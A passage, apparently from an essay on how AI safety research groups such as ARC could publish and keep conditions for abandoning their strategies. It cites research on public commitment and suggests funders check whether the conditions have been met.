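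A year later the figure is 70%, and the comparison starts at once. Requiring two reviews for a smaller change protects the group from swings in the forecasts like those of 2025, but it can cause a delay of up to six months, an eighth of a four-year timeline. To limit the harm from such swings, the condition should start a review rather than a pivot, since a needless pivot may waste years and a needless review only a few weeks.

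In a simpler statement on its site, ARC says it expects to keep working on similar theoretical problems until it becomes more pessimistic about solving them or grows enough to branch out. That is more than 80,000 Hours offered when it narrowed its focus, but ARC's statement has no date and doesn't specify how pessimistic ARC would have to become, so an outsider can't tell whether the condition has already been met. It doesn't mention timelines either.

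Publishing a strategy might make it harder for a group to abandon. *Managerial Overcommitment in Corporate Acquisition Processes* describes a simulated company takeover in which participants stayed more committed to the purchase after bad news if their decision had been public, if they had made it personally, or if they had rivals for the target. Experience with acquisitions did not prevent this. Publishing the conditions for dropping a strategy along with the strategy itself may offset the effect of making it public, but nobody seems to have tested that.

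Groups can also ignore their conditions, reinterpret them, or withdraw them when keeping them looks too burdensome, as Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. An institute that gets less scrutiny than Anthropic could let its conditions lapse without anyone noticing. Someone outside the staff has to check, and a funder is well placed to because it already reads a yearly report from the institute. It could ask which of the conditions have occurred and what the institute did about them.
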